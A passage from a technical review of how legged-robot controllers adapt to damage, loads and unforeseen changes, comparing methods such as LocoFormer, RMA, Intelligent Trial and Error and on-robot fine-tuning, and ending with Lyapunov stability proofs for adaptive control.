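Half a second of motion may be enough to estimate the load on a familiar robot, but not to identify what kind of body the policy is controlling. Liu and colleagues therefore gave LocoFormer, the policy trained on about 100,000 random robot bodies, a longer memory of about 18 seconds. The bodies include bipeds and quadrupeds, with and without wheels. The policy receives no description of its body and must infer how to control it from the effects of its commands.

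In each training episode, the policy makes as many attempts at walking with the same body as fit into a randomly chosen practice time, then makes a final attempt. Its memory carries over between attempts, even after a fall, and training maximizes the total reward over all of them. A movement that causes a fall in the first attempt can therefore be worthwhile if it reveals how to walk in later ones. RMA's adaptation module, by contrast, learns only to reproduce an answer supplied by the simulator.

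The memory uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which can use information stored at many earlier moments. LocoFormer divides the history into segments of 128 control steps. Each of its six layers can use what the layer below stored for the previous segment, so each layer extends the reach by one segment. Including the current segment, the memory can span up to 7 × 128 = 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second.

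Liu and colleagues tested the policy on simulated versions of ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. Each robot had 1,000 trials on rough ground, and its score was the average fraction of the distance to a goal that it covered.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Separate policy trained on each robot | 0.99 |
| LocoFormer after five seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| LocoFormer at once | 0.96 |
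| Transformer with a description of the body but only 64 steps of memory | 0.78 |
| Recurrent network with LocoFormer's training | 0.37 |

A recurrent network also has a memory, but it compresses the entire past into a fixed-size set of numbers. Its low score shows that training on random bodies with some form of memory is not enough by itself. Practice helped most on the TRON1, a biped without ankles, where five seconds of practice raised LocoFormer's score from 0.87 to 0.96.

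The ten test robots were new, but most were similar to bodies used in training, because Liu and colleagues had designed the random bodies on principles common to existing legged robots. Exceptions included the Berkeley Humanoid, which has more angled hip joints than any of the random bipeds, and the Unitree G1, whose joint axes are offset in a way that the program never generated.

Liu and colleagues also ran a stricter test that doubled the ranges of the randomized quantities. They measured how long simulated robots stayed up in six-second runs, with 50,000 runs for each amount of practice. With long-memory policies, all four body types stayed up longer when they had more time to practise, whereas short-memory policies stopped improving after a few hundred milliseconds. Long memory therefore remains useful beyond the training ranges. But the test varied only quantities that the designers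 had already chosen to randomize, and many of the draws still fell within the original ranges.

The tests on real robots included new kinds of change. When a knee locked on a walking Unitree Go2, the robot tipped forward, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two to three seconds. A robot whose lower legs had been cut off stepped in place for seven to eight seconds before swinging its thighs widely and moving forward. Another robot, operating as a biped without ankle motors, fell on its first attempt but walked stably on its third.

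Liu and colleagues describe these as individual demonstrations and give no success rates, so they show that the policy can work but not how often it does. Because the policy adapts across attempts, the robot may also fall before it walks successfully. A small robot on a laboratory floor can survive a fall or two while it learns, but a humanoid on a staircase may not get another attempt.

### Calculating the disturbance from physics

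The eight numbers in RMA and the activity inside LocoFormer have no physical units. Two controllers from 2026 add an estimate in physical units. PACE, by Han and colleagues, controls the Lite3 quadruped, and *ADAPT* controls the Unitree G1 humanoid. Both calculate the force or torque that a physical model of the robot cannot account for.

The calculation is easiest to follow for a single joint. Its momentum *p* is its inertia times its speed, and momentum changes at a rate equal to the total torque. If *d* is the unexplained torque, the estimate *d̂* is:

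d̂(t) = L × [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (known torques + d̂) ds ]

The known torques are the motor torque and everything else the model can calculate, such as gravity. The bracket contains the change in momentum that neither these torques nor the estimate so far accounts for, so d̂ moves toward *d* at a rate of L × (d − d̂). Because the formula uses speed but not acceleration, it avoids the noisy calculation that made one version of the Lite3's controller fail.

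Suppose a payload suddenly adds 5.5 newton-metres to the torque a knee needs. With L = 1, the value Han and colleagues use, the estimate reaches 3.5 newton-metres after one second and 5.2 after three. *ADAPT* uses L = 3, which makes the estimate respond three times as fast before additional filtering, but a higher L also amplifies sensor noise.

This is fast enough for a payload but slow for a push. During a constant disturbance lasting 0.48 seconds, like the 80-newton push on the Lite3, an estimate with L = 1 reaches at most 38 percent of the disturbance's size. Han and colleagues therefore attribute the Lite3's fast recovery to the policy and the correction working together, not to the speed of the estimate.

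PACE subtracts the estimated torque from the motor command and passes the estimate to the policy, which also has an RMA-like adaptation module. ADAPT passes the estimate only to the policy, as 35 numbers covering the trunk and 29 joints.

Han and colleagues tested the two uses separately on the real Lite3, with policies trained on at most 3 kilograms of added mass:

| Controller | Largest payload carried | Successful 16 cm steps down |
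|---|---|---|
| History-based adaptation only | 7.5 kg | 0 of 5 |
| With torque correction | 11 kg | 0 of 5 |
| With torque correction and estimate passed to the policy | 11.5 kg | 5 of 5 |

Most of the extra payload came from the torque correction, which does not depend on a neural network identifying the load. On the step, the improvement came from the policy's use of the estimate. On large rocks, the complete controller succeeded in three of five trials and the version with only the torque correction in four, but five trials each are too few to show which is better.

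In the *ADAPT* tests, the humanoid followed speed commands more accurately than a comparison policy under simulated forces of 60 newtons, above the 40 used in training. With 4 kilograms in one hand, also outside its training conditions, the real robot leaned away from the load. Under the comparison policy, the load pulled the robot's body over and it drifted further to the side. Each policy had three trials on the real robot for each combination of load and speed.

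An estimate based on physics is not limited to the range of disturbances used in training, but its accuracy depends on the physical model. *ADAPT* reports larger errors on the real humanoid than in simulation, because joint friction and errors in the motor model also count as disturbances. The controller also responds late to sudden pushes and foot impacts. Even with an accurate estimate, the robot may be unable to respond if its motors are already at their limit or the foot it needs to push with is in the air. When the estimate goes to a neural network, it is also uncertain how the network will respond to values larger than any in its training.

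### General ability or recognition of trained conditions

The results outside the training ranges could mean that these controllers have learned a general ability to adapt, or that they recognize conditions similar to those they were trained on.

LocoFormer provides the best evidence for general skill. None of its training robots had cut-off lower legs, yet the policy found a way to move a robot that did, and it improved from one attempt to the next, as in trial-and-error learning. The robot took a long time to succeed, which also suggests that the policy was not simply retrieving a gait it had already learned.

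In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest a mechanism that could let a controller adapt to changes that it did not encounter in training. They trained a network on simulated robots with different masses but the same joint damping (resistance that grows with speed). When they later varied the damping, the network arranged the new values in a consistent order. Extra mass and extra damping both resist motion, so a network that has learned to measure resistance can respond to either. The transfer failed when the new quantity had a much stronger effect than anything in training.

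One reason to think RMA recognizes conditions is that every correct answer in its training describes a condition on its list of 17 quantities. In locked-knee tests by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, only the policy that had trained with locked joints stayed up throughout, which supports this view.

Xu and colleagues tested a similar failure on four standard simulated robots by disabling one motor during each run. The scores below count only the reward earned after the failure, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows.

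| Simulated robot | Randomized training without adaptation | RMA | Xu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 182 | 394 | 596 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 739 | 292 | 952 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, long body) | 1,593 | 2,862 | 2,071 |
| Ant (four legs) | 1,533 | 72 | 1,003 |

RMA did better than randomized training without adaptation on two robots and much worse on the other two. Xu and colleagues' own method, which groups motions by their effects, did better than RMA on three robots but worse than randomized training without adaptation on the four-legged one. On this evidence, history-based adaptation is not a dependable response to an unlisted failure and can make performance worse.

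Evidence from tasks other than walking also counts against a general ability to adapt. *Vintix* (2025) describes a model that learns simulated control tasks from its recent history. On tasks outside its training, it reached 47 percent of expert performance at unlocking a door but did no better than chance at picking objects from a bin.

The two explanations agree on many cases. A controller can handle an unlisted disturbance if the robot moves much as it did under some trained condition and if the response to that condition also suits the real one. A 12-kilogram load meets both requirements for a controller trained with 6 kilograms, because the robot mainly has to push harder. A foot caught between rocks may meet only the first. The leg moves less than commanded, as it would under a heavy load, but the robot should pull back, because pushing harder may wedge the foot further.

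LocoFormer's adaptation to cut legs is harder to explain as recognition of a condition seen in training, though some of its random training robots may have had short legs or stiff knees. The clearest test would be to leave one kind of disturbance out of training and measure the success rate on it, as *Saving the Limping* did for locked joints. A buyer told that a controller "adapts to the unexpected" could ask which disturbances the supplier deliberately left out of training, and how often the robot fell when they occurred.

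### When nothing in training resembles the input

RMA's adaptation module always outputs eight numbers and has no output reserved for "unknown". Its output for an unfamiliar history depends on what training does and does not determine.

Training minimizes the average of ‖φ(h) − z‖² over the histories *h* that occur in simulation. If a history occurs under several conditions, the output with the smallest error is the average of their *z* values, which can be useless. For example, in the one-number system whose error either triples or triples with its sign reversed, the average of a = 3 and a = −3 is 0. A controller using that estimate would apply no correction, although both cases need a strong one.

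Xu and colleagues point out that a similar average can arise when conditions change partway through the module's half-second history. In their tests, when mass, friction and similar quantities changed by up to 10 percent during a run, RMA's score fell by less than 2 percent on three robots but by about 40 percent on the four-legged one, from 1,033 to 623.

A history that never occurs in training does not affect the training error, so two networks can have the same training error and give very different outputs for that history. Which output the real robot gets depends on incidental details such as the network's shape and its random starting weights.

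*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that a network's output often approaches a constant as its inputs move away from the training data. This constant is close to the best guess the network could make without any input. For RMA, that guess would be the average *z* in training, so a robot that has lost a foot would walk as if it had all four and were carrying an ordinary load. Neural networks only tend to behave this way, so nobody can rely on it for a particular robot.

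A better estimate might not help either, because the policy may have no suitable gait for any *z*. In the tests with a disabled motor, Xu and colleagues also used a program to search for the *z* that gave RMA's policy the highest reward. With the *z* it found, the policy scored 356 on the four-legged robot, still far below the 1,533 of plain randomization. The search was imperfect, since on HalfCheetah it did worse than RMA's own estimate, but the low score suggests that much of the problem was the policy's limited range of gaits.

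Feedback can then compound the error. A wrong estimate leads to an unsuitable command, which moves the robot into a less familiar state and gives the module a history even less like those it was trained on. Training the module on data collected while its own estimates steer the robot reduces this problem for simulated conditions, but no such data exist for conditions that the simulator cannot produce.

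No performance bound applies in this situation, because every available bound, including the theorem on randomized simulations and the PAC-Bayes bounds, requires some connection between training and use. Han and colleagues' error bound doesn't require a training range, but it covers only the estimated torque, not whether the robot stays up.

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward a policy that uses an estimate like RMA's can lose when the robot's dynamics change. The bound grows with how sharply the estimate reacts to changes in motion. It assumes that, for every state and command, the total variation distance between the old and new dynamics, which ranges from 0 to 1, is at most some number ε. If a motor dies, the robot's next state may be one that was practically impossible before, and ε must then be close to 1. Almost any two systems satisfy the assumption with such a large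 ε, even when a policy that works on one fails completely on the other, so the assumption no longer meaningfully limits how much the new robot can differ from the old one.

A better proof would still need such an assumption. For any frozen policy, there is a possible fault that makes its corrections harmful, such as a motor that starts to turn in the wrong direction. The sensor readings before the fault can be identical to those of a healthy robot, so the policy cannot predict the fault, however much memory it has. Once the fault occurs, whether the policy responds correctly depends on what training happened to teach it about motions it had never produced.

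## Learning on the robot after an unforeseen change

Learning on the robot uses data from the damaged or overloaded body, whereas a frozen policy has to rely on its training. But the robot has to gather this data while it walks badly. It needs working sensors, a measure of how well it is walking, enough time, and often the ability to survive a few falls.

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a four-legged robot that rebuilt a model of its own body after damage. The robot made a movement and recorded how its trunk tilted, and a program searched for simulated bodies that would have tilted the same way. The program kept 15 candidate bodies and chose a next movement for which their predictions differed strongly, so that the result would rule out as many wrong candidates as possible. After 16 movements, it used the best candidate to find a gait in simulation. When the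 robot lost part of a leg, the program used the same procedure to find a body with one shorter leg and a new gait to suit it. Choosing movements this way kept the number of trials small. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover could not perform hundreds of thousands of trials, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

### Searching a library of gaits

Cully and colleagues' Intelligent Trial and Error searches for a working gait without first diagnosing the damage. Their robot has six legs and 18 motors, and each gait has 36 parameters, such as how far a joint swings and when. Searching all 36 on a damaged robot would take too long, so most of the search happens in simulation before deployment.

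The library of gaits is a grid with one axis per leg. Each axis gives the share of time its leg spends on the ground, in five levels from 0 to 100 percent, so the grid has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The program repeatedly picks a stored gait, changes some of its numbers at random and simulates the result. The new gait replaces the one already in its cell if it is faster. After 40 million rounds, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, about 13,000 cells held a gait. Engineers need to do this only once for each robot design.

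#### One update

The simulated speeds in the library describe an undamaged robot. To correct them, Cully and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every gait a predicted speed and an uncertainty. When the robot tries a gait, the program applies part of the surprise to similar gaits. Leaving out a tiny allowance for measurement noise, the prediction for any gait *x* after a first test of gait A is:

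new prediction for x = old prediction for x + k(x, A) × (measured speed of A − predicted speed of A)

Here k(x, A) is the correlation between the two gaits, which falls from 1 toward 0 as they differ more in how they use the legs. With this robot's settings, it is 0.8 if the only difference is that one leg spends 22 percentage points more time on the ground, and about 0.1 if four legs each differ by 44 points.

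Suppose the robot loses a leg and the library holds only three gaits. The program tries gait A first because it has the highest predicted speed, but the robot moves at only 0.04 metres per second, 0.28 less than predicted.

| Gait | Correlation with A | Predicted speed before the test (m/s) | Predicted speed after the test (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.076 |
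| C | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.222 |

The one bad result lowers B's prediction by 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224 and C's by only 0.028, so the robot skips B and tries C next, even though C started with the lowest prediction.

The program actually picks the gait with the highest value of prediction + 0.05 × uncertainty, so that the search does not overlook gaits about which little is known. Every gait starts with an uncertainty of 1. After the test of A, the uncertainty is about 0.6 for B and 0.99 for C, which gives totals of 0.106 and 0.272, so the program still picks C.

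The search stops when the best measured speed is at least 90 percent of the highest current prediction for any gait. After the test of A, the threshold is 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.2 metres per second and the best measured speed is only 0.04, so the search continues. If C then reaches 0.21, the search ends. The threshold falls when tests go badly, so if severe damage lowered every prediction to 0.05 metres per second, the program would accept a gait that reached 0.045. The stopping rule therefore limits wasted tests but does not guarantee a useful speed.

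#### Results on the damaged robot

Cully and colleagues tested the robot in six conditions, with 40 runs in each. They compared the results with those of a standard hand-designed gait that always keeps three feet on the ground.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Median after the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
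| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to the tip of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

For the four kinds of unrepaired damage, the median search took 8 trials and 66 seconds, and one run in twenty took longer than 134 seconds. The library's gaits are a third faster than the standard gait even on the undamaged robot, but that advantage cannot explain a fivefold difference after the loss of a leg. The results come from 240 runs on hardware, which makes them much stronger evidence than the five-trial tests common in the field.

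In two of the 240 runs, the search reached its limit of 20 tests. Without this limit, the search could try the whole library in the worst case, which would take about 29 hours at 8 seconds per test.

In a second experiment, Cully and colleagues damaged a robotic arm in 14 ways and ran the search 15 times for each. The arm reached its target in every run for 12 of the damage conditions. In the other two, the poses it needed lay outside the library, and it reached the target in only 60 and 80 percent of runs.

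Engineers also have to choose the distance over which one test result affects the predictions for other gaits. At the chosen setting, each test noticeably changes the predictions for 10 percent of the library. Doubling the distance raises this to 80 percent, which makes the search faster but more likely to dismiss a good gait untested. If the distance is halved, the program learns almost nothing about neighbouring gaits from each test.

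The robot measures its progress with a depth camera, so the camera must still work after the damage. The robot sometimes flipped over, and the camera software returned absurd distances, which the program counted as zero. The search therefore scores a flip the same as a gait that goes nowhere, with no extra penalty. That is acceptable for a small six-legged robot in a laboratory, but not for one on a raised walkway.

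### When short trials mislead

Each trial updates the predictions, but it also leaves the robot in a new place, perhaps tilted or still moving, and the next trial starts from there. A gait that works for a second or two may also get worse later. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) studies both problems on a simulated six-legged robot.

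Before deployment, Kim's program runs candidate gaits for twelve segments of 0.75 seconds and then for another 3 seconds, to learn how well each one keeps working. After damage, it tries a gait for 0.75 seconds, extends the trial by another 0.75 seconds if the gait looks viable, and then runs the best gait found so far. It makes at most ten such trials without resetting the robot. The program favors gaits whose results it can predict well, because it subtracts a penalty for uncertainty where Intelligent Trial and Error adds a bonus.

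Kim compared the new program with a search modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error and with a robot that kept its original gait, using 108 tasks that covered amputated, broken and locked legs. The new program ended with a very poor gait 27.8 percentage points less often than the other search and 17.6 points less often than the robot that did not adapt. By subtraction, the other search ended with a very poor gait about 10 points more often than the robot that did not adapt.

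This does not overturn the results on the real six-legged robot, where the search had 13,000 gaits to choose from and the robot walked for five seconds per test. Kim's version of the search had 24 gaits and trials of at most 1.5 seconds, and Kim does not present it as a reproduction of the original method. The damage was also less unexpected for the new program, because its preparation included the same three kinds of damage on the three legs not used in the test. The program also received the type and location of the damage as an input, which the competing search did not. Part of its advantage may come from this information, although Kim's own tests during development suggest that the cautious treatment of uncertainty is the clearest cause.

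### Correcting the commands and leaving the controller alone

A robot carrying a load can often still walk, but less steadily. For such cases, Fey and colleagues add a program that adjusts the velocity commands sent to the existing controller without changing the controller itself. The method relies on the fact that a working controller settles into a steady gait when given a constant command.

A small network predicts the robot's steady velocity from the last 100 milliseconds of commands and footfall timing. Fey and colleagues trained it in simulation without disturbances, and discarded the first two seconds of data after each new command so that the network would not learn the robot's temporary reactions. The error *e* is the predicted velocity minus the measured velocity, and it is large when something has knocked the robot out of its steady gait.

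A second model predicts how the error develops. For a single direction of motion and with no memory, it would be:

e(t+1) = a × e(t) + b × Δu(t)

Δu is the program's change to the velocity command. Suppose a = 0.95, b = −0.1 and the robot is moving 0.2 metres per second too slowly. Raising the command by 0.5 should reduce the error to 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. The real model uses ten recent errors in each of three directions, and an MPC program plans the changes several steps ahead.

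Finding *b* requires disturbing the commands and observing the effect, which is dangerous on a robot that is already unsteady. Fey and colleagues therefore collected these data in four minutes of simulation. On the robot, the program can then compare each prediction with what happens. If the predicted error at the next step in the example is 0.14 and the actual error is 0.16, the program adjusts *a* and *b*. The updates are deliberately small, so at first the corrections depend mostly on what the model learned in simulation.

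In the main hardware test, with the Mini Cheetah and the box of water, the robot fell in one of three trials under its original controller. With the added program, it swayed less in all three trials, the swaying died out faster, and the robot did not fall. The swaying is better evidence than the falls, because a robot that falls in a third of such trials would still get through three in a row about 30 percent of the time. Fey and colleagues do not report a hardware test with the updates switched off, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from the extra feedback.

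The added program can start correcting without a period of practice, but the original controller must still be able to keep the robot in a steady gait. Changing velocity commands cannot produce a three-legged gait in a controller that has none, so the method is better suited to a shifting load than to a missing leg.

### Relearning the robot's dynamics

Dai and colleagues tested a more thorough approach on the TRON 1, a 19-kilogram biped whose legs end in points. It had to walk with 15 kilograms on its trunk, about 80 percent of its own weight, and on oiled ground. Both conditions lay outside the original policy's design set. The method has four phases:

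1. In simulation, the policy learns to walk while a second network, the dynamics model, learns to predict the robot's next state from its recent states and commands.
2. After the change, the real robot walks for about 30 minutes under 20 different policies.
3. These recordings correct the dynamics model.
4. The policy practises inside the corrected model, as it would in a simulator, without using the robot.

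#### Five methods compared

Dai and colleagues compared this method with four others in a different simulator from the one used for training. Each robot received 100 ten-second velocity commands, and the success rate is the share of commands it carried out without failing. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Method | Success with 15 kg | Success on oil |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization (up to 3 kg, friction from 0.4) | 3.3% | 53.7% |
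| Wide randomization (up to 20 kg, friction from 0.05) | 0% | 0% |
| RMA, trained on the wide ranges | 70.0% | 94.7% |
| Parameter fitting | 96.0% | 0% |
| Learned dynamics model | 97.3% | 98.7% |

Wide randomization has two zeros because its policy sank into a deep crouch, on its knees under the load. The crouch kept the robot stable, but Dai and colleagues counted it as a failure. An operator who only wanted the robot not to fall might count it as a success. RMA covered the same ranges and did much better because it could adjust its gait to the conditions.

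Parameter fitting failed for a different reason. A program replayed the recorded movements in a simulator and searched for the added mass and friction coefficient that best reproduced them. The policy then trained with these values. A mass setting can represent a rigid load, and under the load this method did almost as well as the learned model. On oil, however, the program estimated a friction coefficient of 0.89, while the true value was 0.25. A foot carrying the robot's full weight of about 186 newtons could therefore push sideways with up to 166 newtons in training, but only 47 newtons on the simulated oil.

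Dai and colleagues attribute the failure to this biased estimate. A plausible cause of the bias is that friction affects a foot's motion only when the foot slips. While the foot grips, the simulator produces the same movement for any sufficiently high friction coefficient, so errors elsewhere in the simulator can pull the estimate in the wrong direction. The learned model used the same recordings but was not limited to fitting them with two numbers.

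The learned model had a large advantage over RMA under the load and a small one on oil, but RMA used no data from the changed robot. Under the load, RMA's results also varied widely between training runs, and average joint power was 88 watts with the learned model, 118 with parameter fitting and 134 with RMA. Whether half an hour of data collection is worthwhile therefore depends on the change and on how long the robot will have to work under that change.

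#### Why the data came from 20 policies

A policy trained in a learned model can exploit the model's errors. In one test, Dai and colleagues trained the model on data from a single policy. The model predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but in the simulator the robot collapsed at once. The training data contained nothing like the second policy's movements, so training had not corrected the model's predictions for them.

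They then kept the amount of data fixed and drew it from more policies. With data from one policy, the retrained robot reached a score of 0.15, compared with 0.42 for 50 policies and 0.90 for 320. For the adaptation, they selected 20 policies from such a pool, including earlier and slightly worse versions of the trained policy. A robot that only walks carefully therefore provides poor data for learning, so collecting useful data conflicts with avoiding falls.

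Two other precautions, a reward penalty and short practice runs, limit the damage from model errors. The dynamics model has several output networks, and the policy loses reward wherever their predictions disagree. Without this penalty, success on oil fell from 93.6 to 77.6 percent in a further set of simulated tests. With a penalty ten times as strong, success fell to 60.4 percent because the policy hardly explored. Lengthening practice runs from two seconds to 20 reduced success on oil from 93.6 to 12.6 percent, since small prediction errors build up with every step.

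#### Results on the real biped

On the real robot, the adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on oil, while the original policy failed every trial in both conditions. Even with so few trials, the difference between the policies is fairly clear. If the two policies were equally good under the load, the chance that all four successes would come from the adapted one is 5 in 210, or 2.4 percent.

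The main drawback is that the robot must walk for half an hour before the policy improves. During that time it walked under the original policy, which completed no trials in either condition, and under related policies. Dai and colleagues chose policies that were still controllable, but they do not report how often the robot fell, and they leave safe data collection to future work. Each new condition also needs its own recordings, so a robot that carries a load for only an hour would spend half that time learning to carry it.

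### Updating a model and planning with it

In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) also correct a learned model with real data, but the robot then uses the model to plan while it walks. One network predicts the result of a series of commands, and others score that result. On the Unitree Go2 quadruped, the system looks half a second ahead, compares many possible series of commands and combines those with the best scores. This planning requires a laptop with a graphics processor, whereas Dai and colleagues' biped needs only its ordinary policy once training is over.

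After the change, Levy and colleagues update only the network that predicts motion. They freeze the scoring networks because a good state of the robot usually remains good on a different floor, even if reaching it takes different commands. The scores only have to rank good outcomes above bad ones. The robot can then learn by comparing predicted and actual movements, without having to find out by trial which behaviour earns a high reward.

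The Go2 was tested on two sloping panels covered in Teflon, with slippery plastic around its feet, and on two overlapping pads of memory foam. In each test, it made five runs at each of three speeds. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, the robot made clear progress on both surfaces. The update reduced the model's prediction error from 0.076 to 0.019 on a recorded Teflon run that had not been used for the update. Before the update, the model predicted a firm foothold where the foot slipped. Two methods that retrained the policy directly made little or no progress with the same amount of data.

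Freezing the scores was essential. When Levy and colleagues also let the real data change the network that processes the sensor readings, performance collapsed because the scoring networks then received inputs unlike those they were trained on. But frozen scores can limit improvement when they no longer distinguish good behaviour from better. This could matter more after damage than on a slippery floor, because scores learned from an intact quadruped might rank a useful three-legged limp below an attempt to trot that ends in a fall.

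### Small changes to the policy

Other methods let the real robot adjust the policy itself but restrict how much can change. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) put shoes on a Go2, which changed the shape, weight and grip of its feet. They froze the original policy, which has about 190,000 weights, and added small networks with about 5,600 weights that adjust the policy's internal signals and final output. These networks have no effect at first, so the robot starts with its original gait.

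In simulation, flat shoes reduced the robot's average speed in the commanded direction to 67 percent of its barefoot speed. After 30,000 control steps of learning (ten minutes at 50 steps a second), it rose to 93.5 percent. On the real robot, the backward speed rose from 33 to 83 percent of the commanded 0.3 metres per second.

Tsuruhara and colleagues also simulated four more awkward kinds of footwear, including skates and raised wooden sandals. The robot fell in 55.4 percent of these tests with the original policy and in 6.3 percent with the adapted policies. Such footwear would be the hardest to adapt to on hardware, because an operator has to set the robot upright after each fall. The group considers the method impractical where falls are frequent, which can include the changes for which learning brings the largest gain.

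In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) restrict the change even more and count the failures during learning. In each layer of the network, they keep the original table of weights and add a correction made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the robot learns 512 numbers instead of 65,536. If the robot is about to tilt too far, a separate recovery policy takes over and returns it to a stable stance.

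Fine-tuning a fragile trotting policy caused an average of 14.25 failures per run, such as falls or collisions, when the whole policy could change. Adding the recovery policy reduced this to 7.5, and also restricting how much the policy could change reduced it to zero. For jumping, the restricted version still averaged two failures. Much of the danger therefore came from the learning steps, which can make a policy worse before improving it. In Daneshmand and colleagues' tests on a real robot, a motion-capture system measured the robot's position and speed, so an inspection robot on a platform would need another way to measure success.

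A robot also needs a signal to start learning. In Intelligent Trial and Error, the user sets how large a fall in performance triggers the search. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a program that starts fine-tuning when the reward drops significantly and stops once the reward and other measures have largely recovered. The quadruped ANYmal's walking cycle stabilized after an average of 5,000 steps, or four minutes. The real-world test used a small model car, which took about 50,000 steps, or 42 minutes at 20 steps a second, to adapt from its simulation to the laboratory. A car can stop safely whenever learning goes wrong, so its result is little evidence of how a robot that has to balance would perform.

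### What has to survive, and what is assured

The methods differ most in how they measure success and how long the robot must keep moving before it benefits. All need working joint sensors or some other record of what the robot did.

| Method | How the robot measures success | Time on the changed robot | What else must hold | Assured during learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cully and colleagues | Distance walked, from a depth camera | About a minute | The library contains a suitable gait, and the robot survives bad trials | The search ends, but perhaps with a poor gait |
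| Kim (simulation only) | Speed, drift, energy use and stability | Up to about 25 seconds | The program knows the type and place of the damage | No formal guarantee |
| Fey and colleagues | Estimated velocity of the trunk | None before corrections begin | The original controller still produces a steady gait | No formal guarantee |
| Dai and colleagues | Rewards estimated by a network trained in simulation | About 30 minutes | The robot can walk well enough to provide varied data | No limit on falls |
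| Levy and colleagues | Scores from networks trained in simulation | 15 to 30 minutes | The old scores still rank outcomes correctly | No limit on falls |
| Tsuruhara and colleagues | Match between actual and commanded velocity | About 10 minutes, plus time to right the robot | Falls are rare, or an operator is present | Learning starts from the original gait |
| Daneshmand and colleagues | Motion capture in the real tests | Up to an hour in the real tests | The recovery policy still works | Learning starts from the original gait, with no proof against falls |

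The success of the biped in Dai and colleagues' tests is measured using its forward speed, which it cannot sense directly, so a network trained in simulation estimates the speed from the other readings. In a test under the load, adaptation reduced the error of these estimates from 0.49 to 0.11 metres per second, and the estimated total rewards agreed well with the true ones. If damage breaks the relation between joint movement and speed, however, the robot might learn a gait that moves it forward only according to the estimates.

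*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that learn after deployment, ranks three ways of learning by physical risk. Learning directly on the robot is the riskiest, learning on the robot while a person or another robot protects it is less risky, and learning in a reconstruction of its surroundings is the safest. The results of the safer methods depend more on a learned model. The survey also describes DayDreamer, a program that trained robots without a simulator by turning each real movement into many imagined ones. After its initial training, one robot adapted to new disturbances within ten minutes.

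Even a small risk per trial adds up. If each trial has a 1 percent chance of breaking the robot, the chance of breaking it within eight trials, the median number for Intelligent Trial and Error, is 7.7 percent. At 5 percent per trial, it is 34 percent. An operator who can send a technician may prefer that the robot stop and wait, but that option doesn't exist for a rover on another planet.

Some methods come with proofs about safety during learning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents one that explores using a learned model but falls back on a cautious existing policy when the model indicates danger. Its experiments on benchmarks and real hardware agree with its theoretical guarantees. Kim notes that safe versions of Bayesian optimization, the family of search methods that includes Intelligent Trial and Error, likewise enforce safety constraints only under stated assumptions.

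An unforeseen change can invalidate those assumptions. A cautious policy that is safe on an intact quadruped may topple one with a missing leg, and the recovery policy in *SLowRL* could fail in the same way. To keep the guarantee, designers would have to show that the fallback still works on the changed robot, which they could do in advance only for changes they anticipate. For any other change, the robot has to test its fallback afterwards, and a proof that assumes the fallback is safe doesn't cover that first test.

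## Stability proofs for adaptive control and the limits of all feedback

Most methods for learning on a damaged or overloaded robot have no proof that the robot will stay up. Adaptive control, in which a controller updates its parameters by a fixed rule while running, usually comes with a stability proof. The proof can cover any value of an unknown quantity, including values that no designer simulated, but only if the way the quantity enters the equations is known. Without that knowledge, no feedback controller can overcome certain limits, however well it learns.

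### The basic proof

Let *x* be an error, such as how far the trunk leans from upright, and let θ be an unknown constant:

dx/dt = θx + u

If θ = 2 and the correction *u* is zero, the error grows about sevenfold every second. An adaptive controller keeps an estimate θ̂ of the unknown number and uses two rules:

u = −kx − θ̂x

dθ̂/dt = γx²

The term −θ̂x cancels the growth if the estimate is right, and −kx pulls the error back toward zero. The estimate rises whenever there is an error, and the positive number γ sets how fast.

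The proof uses a quantity that combines the error with the mistake in the estimate:

V = x²/2 + (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ)

1. With this correction, dx/dt = (θ − θ̂)x − kx.
2. The first term of V therefore changes at the rate x × dx/dt = (θ − θ̂)x² − kx².
3. Since θ is constant, the second term changes at the rate −(θ − θ̂)x².
4. The two terms containing θ − θ̂ cancel, which leaves dV/dt = −kx².

V is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that resembles stored energy and never increases. It also cannot fall below zero, so the total of kx² over all time is at most the starting value of V. If the error *x* kept returning to some fixed size, the total would eventually exceed that limit, so *x* must approach zero. The result holds for every θ, so nobody has to list the possible values beforehand.

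The estimate need not reach θ, because it stops changing once the error is gone. Suppose θ = 2, k = 0.5 and γ = 4, with a starting error of 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0. The error goes to zero, but the estimate settles at about 3.01. An engineer who read θ̂ as a measurement of the robot's condition would get a value about 50% too high.

### How large the error can become

The proof also says little about what happens on the way. Since V never increases, the only limit it gives on the error is:

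x² ≤ x(0)² + (θ − θ̂(0))²/γ

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.01 + 4/4 = 1.01, so the proof guarantees only that the error stays below about 1.0, ten times its starting size. The actual peak is about 0.76.

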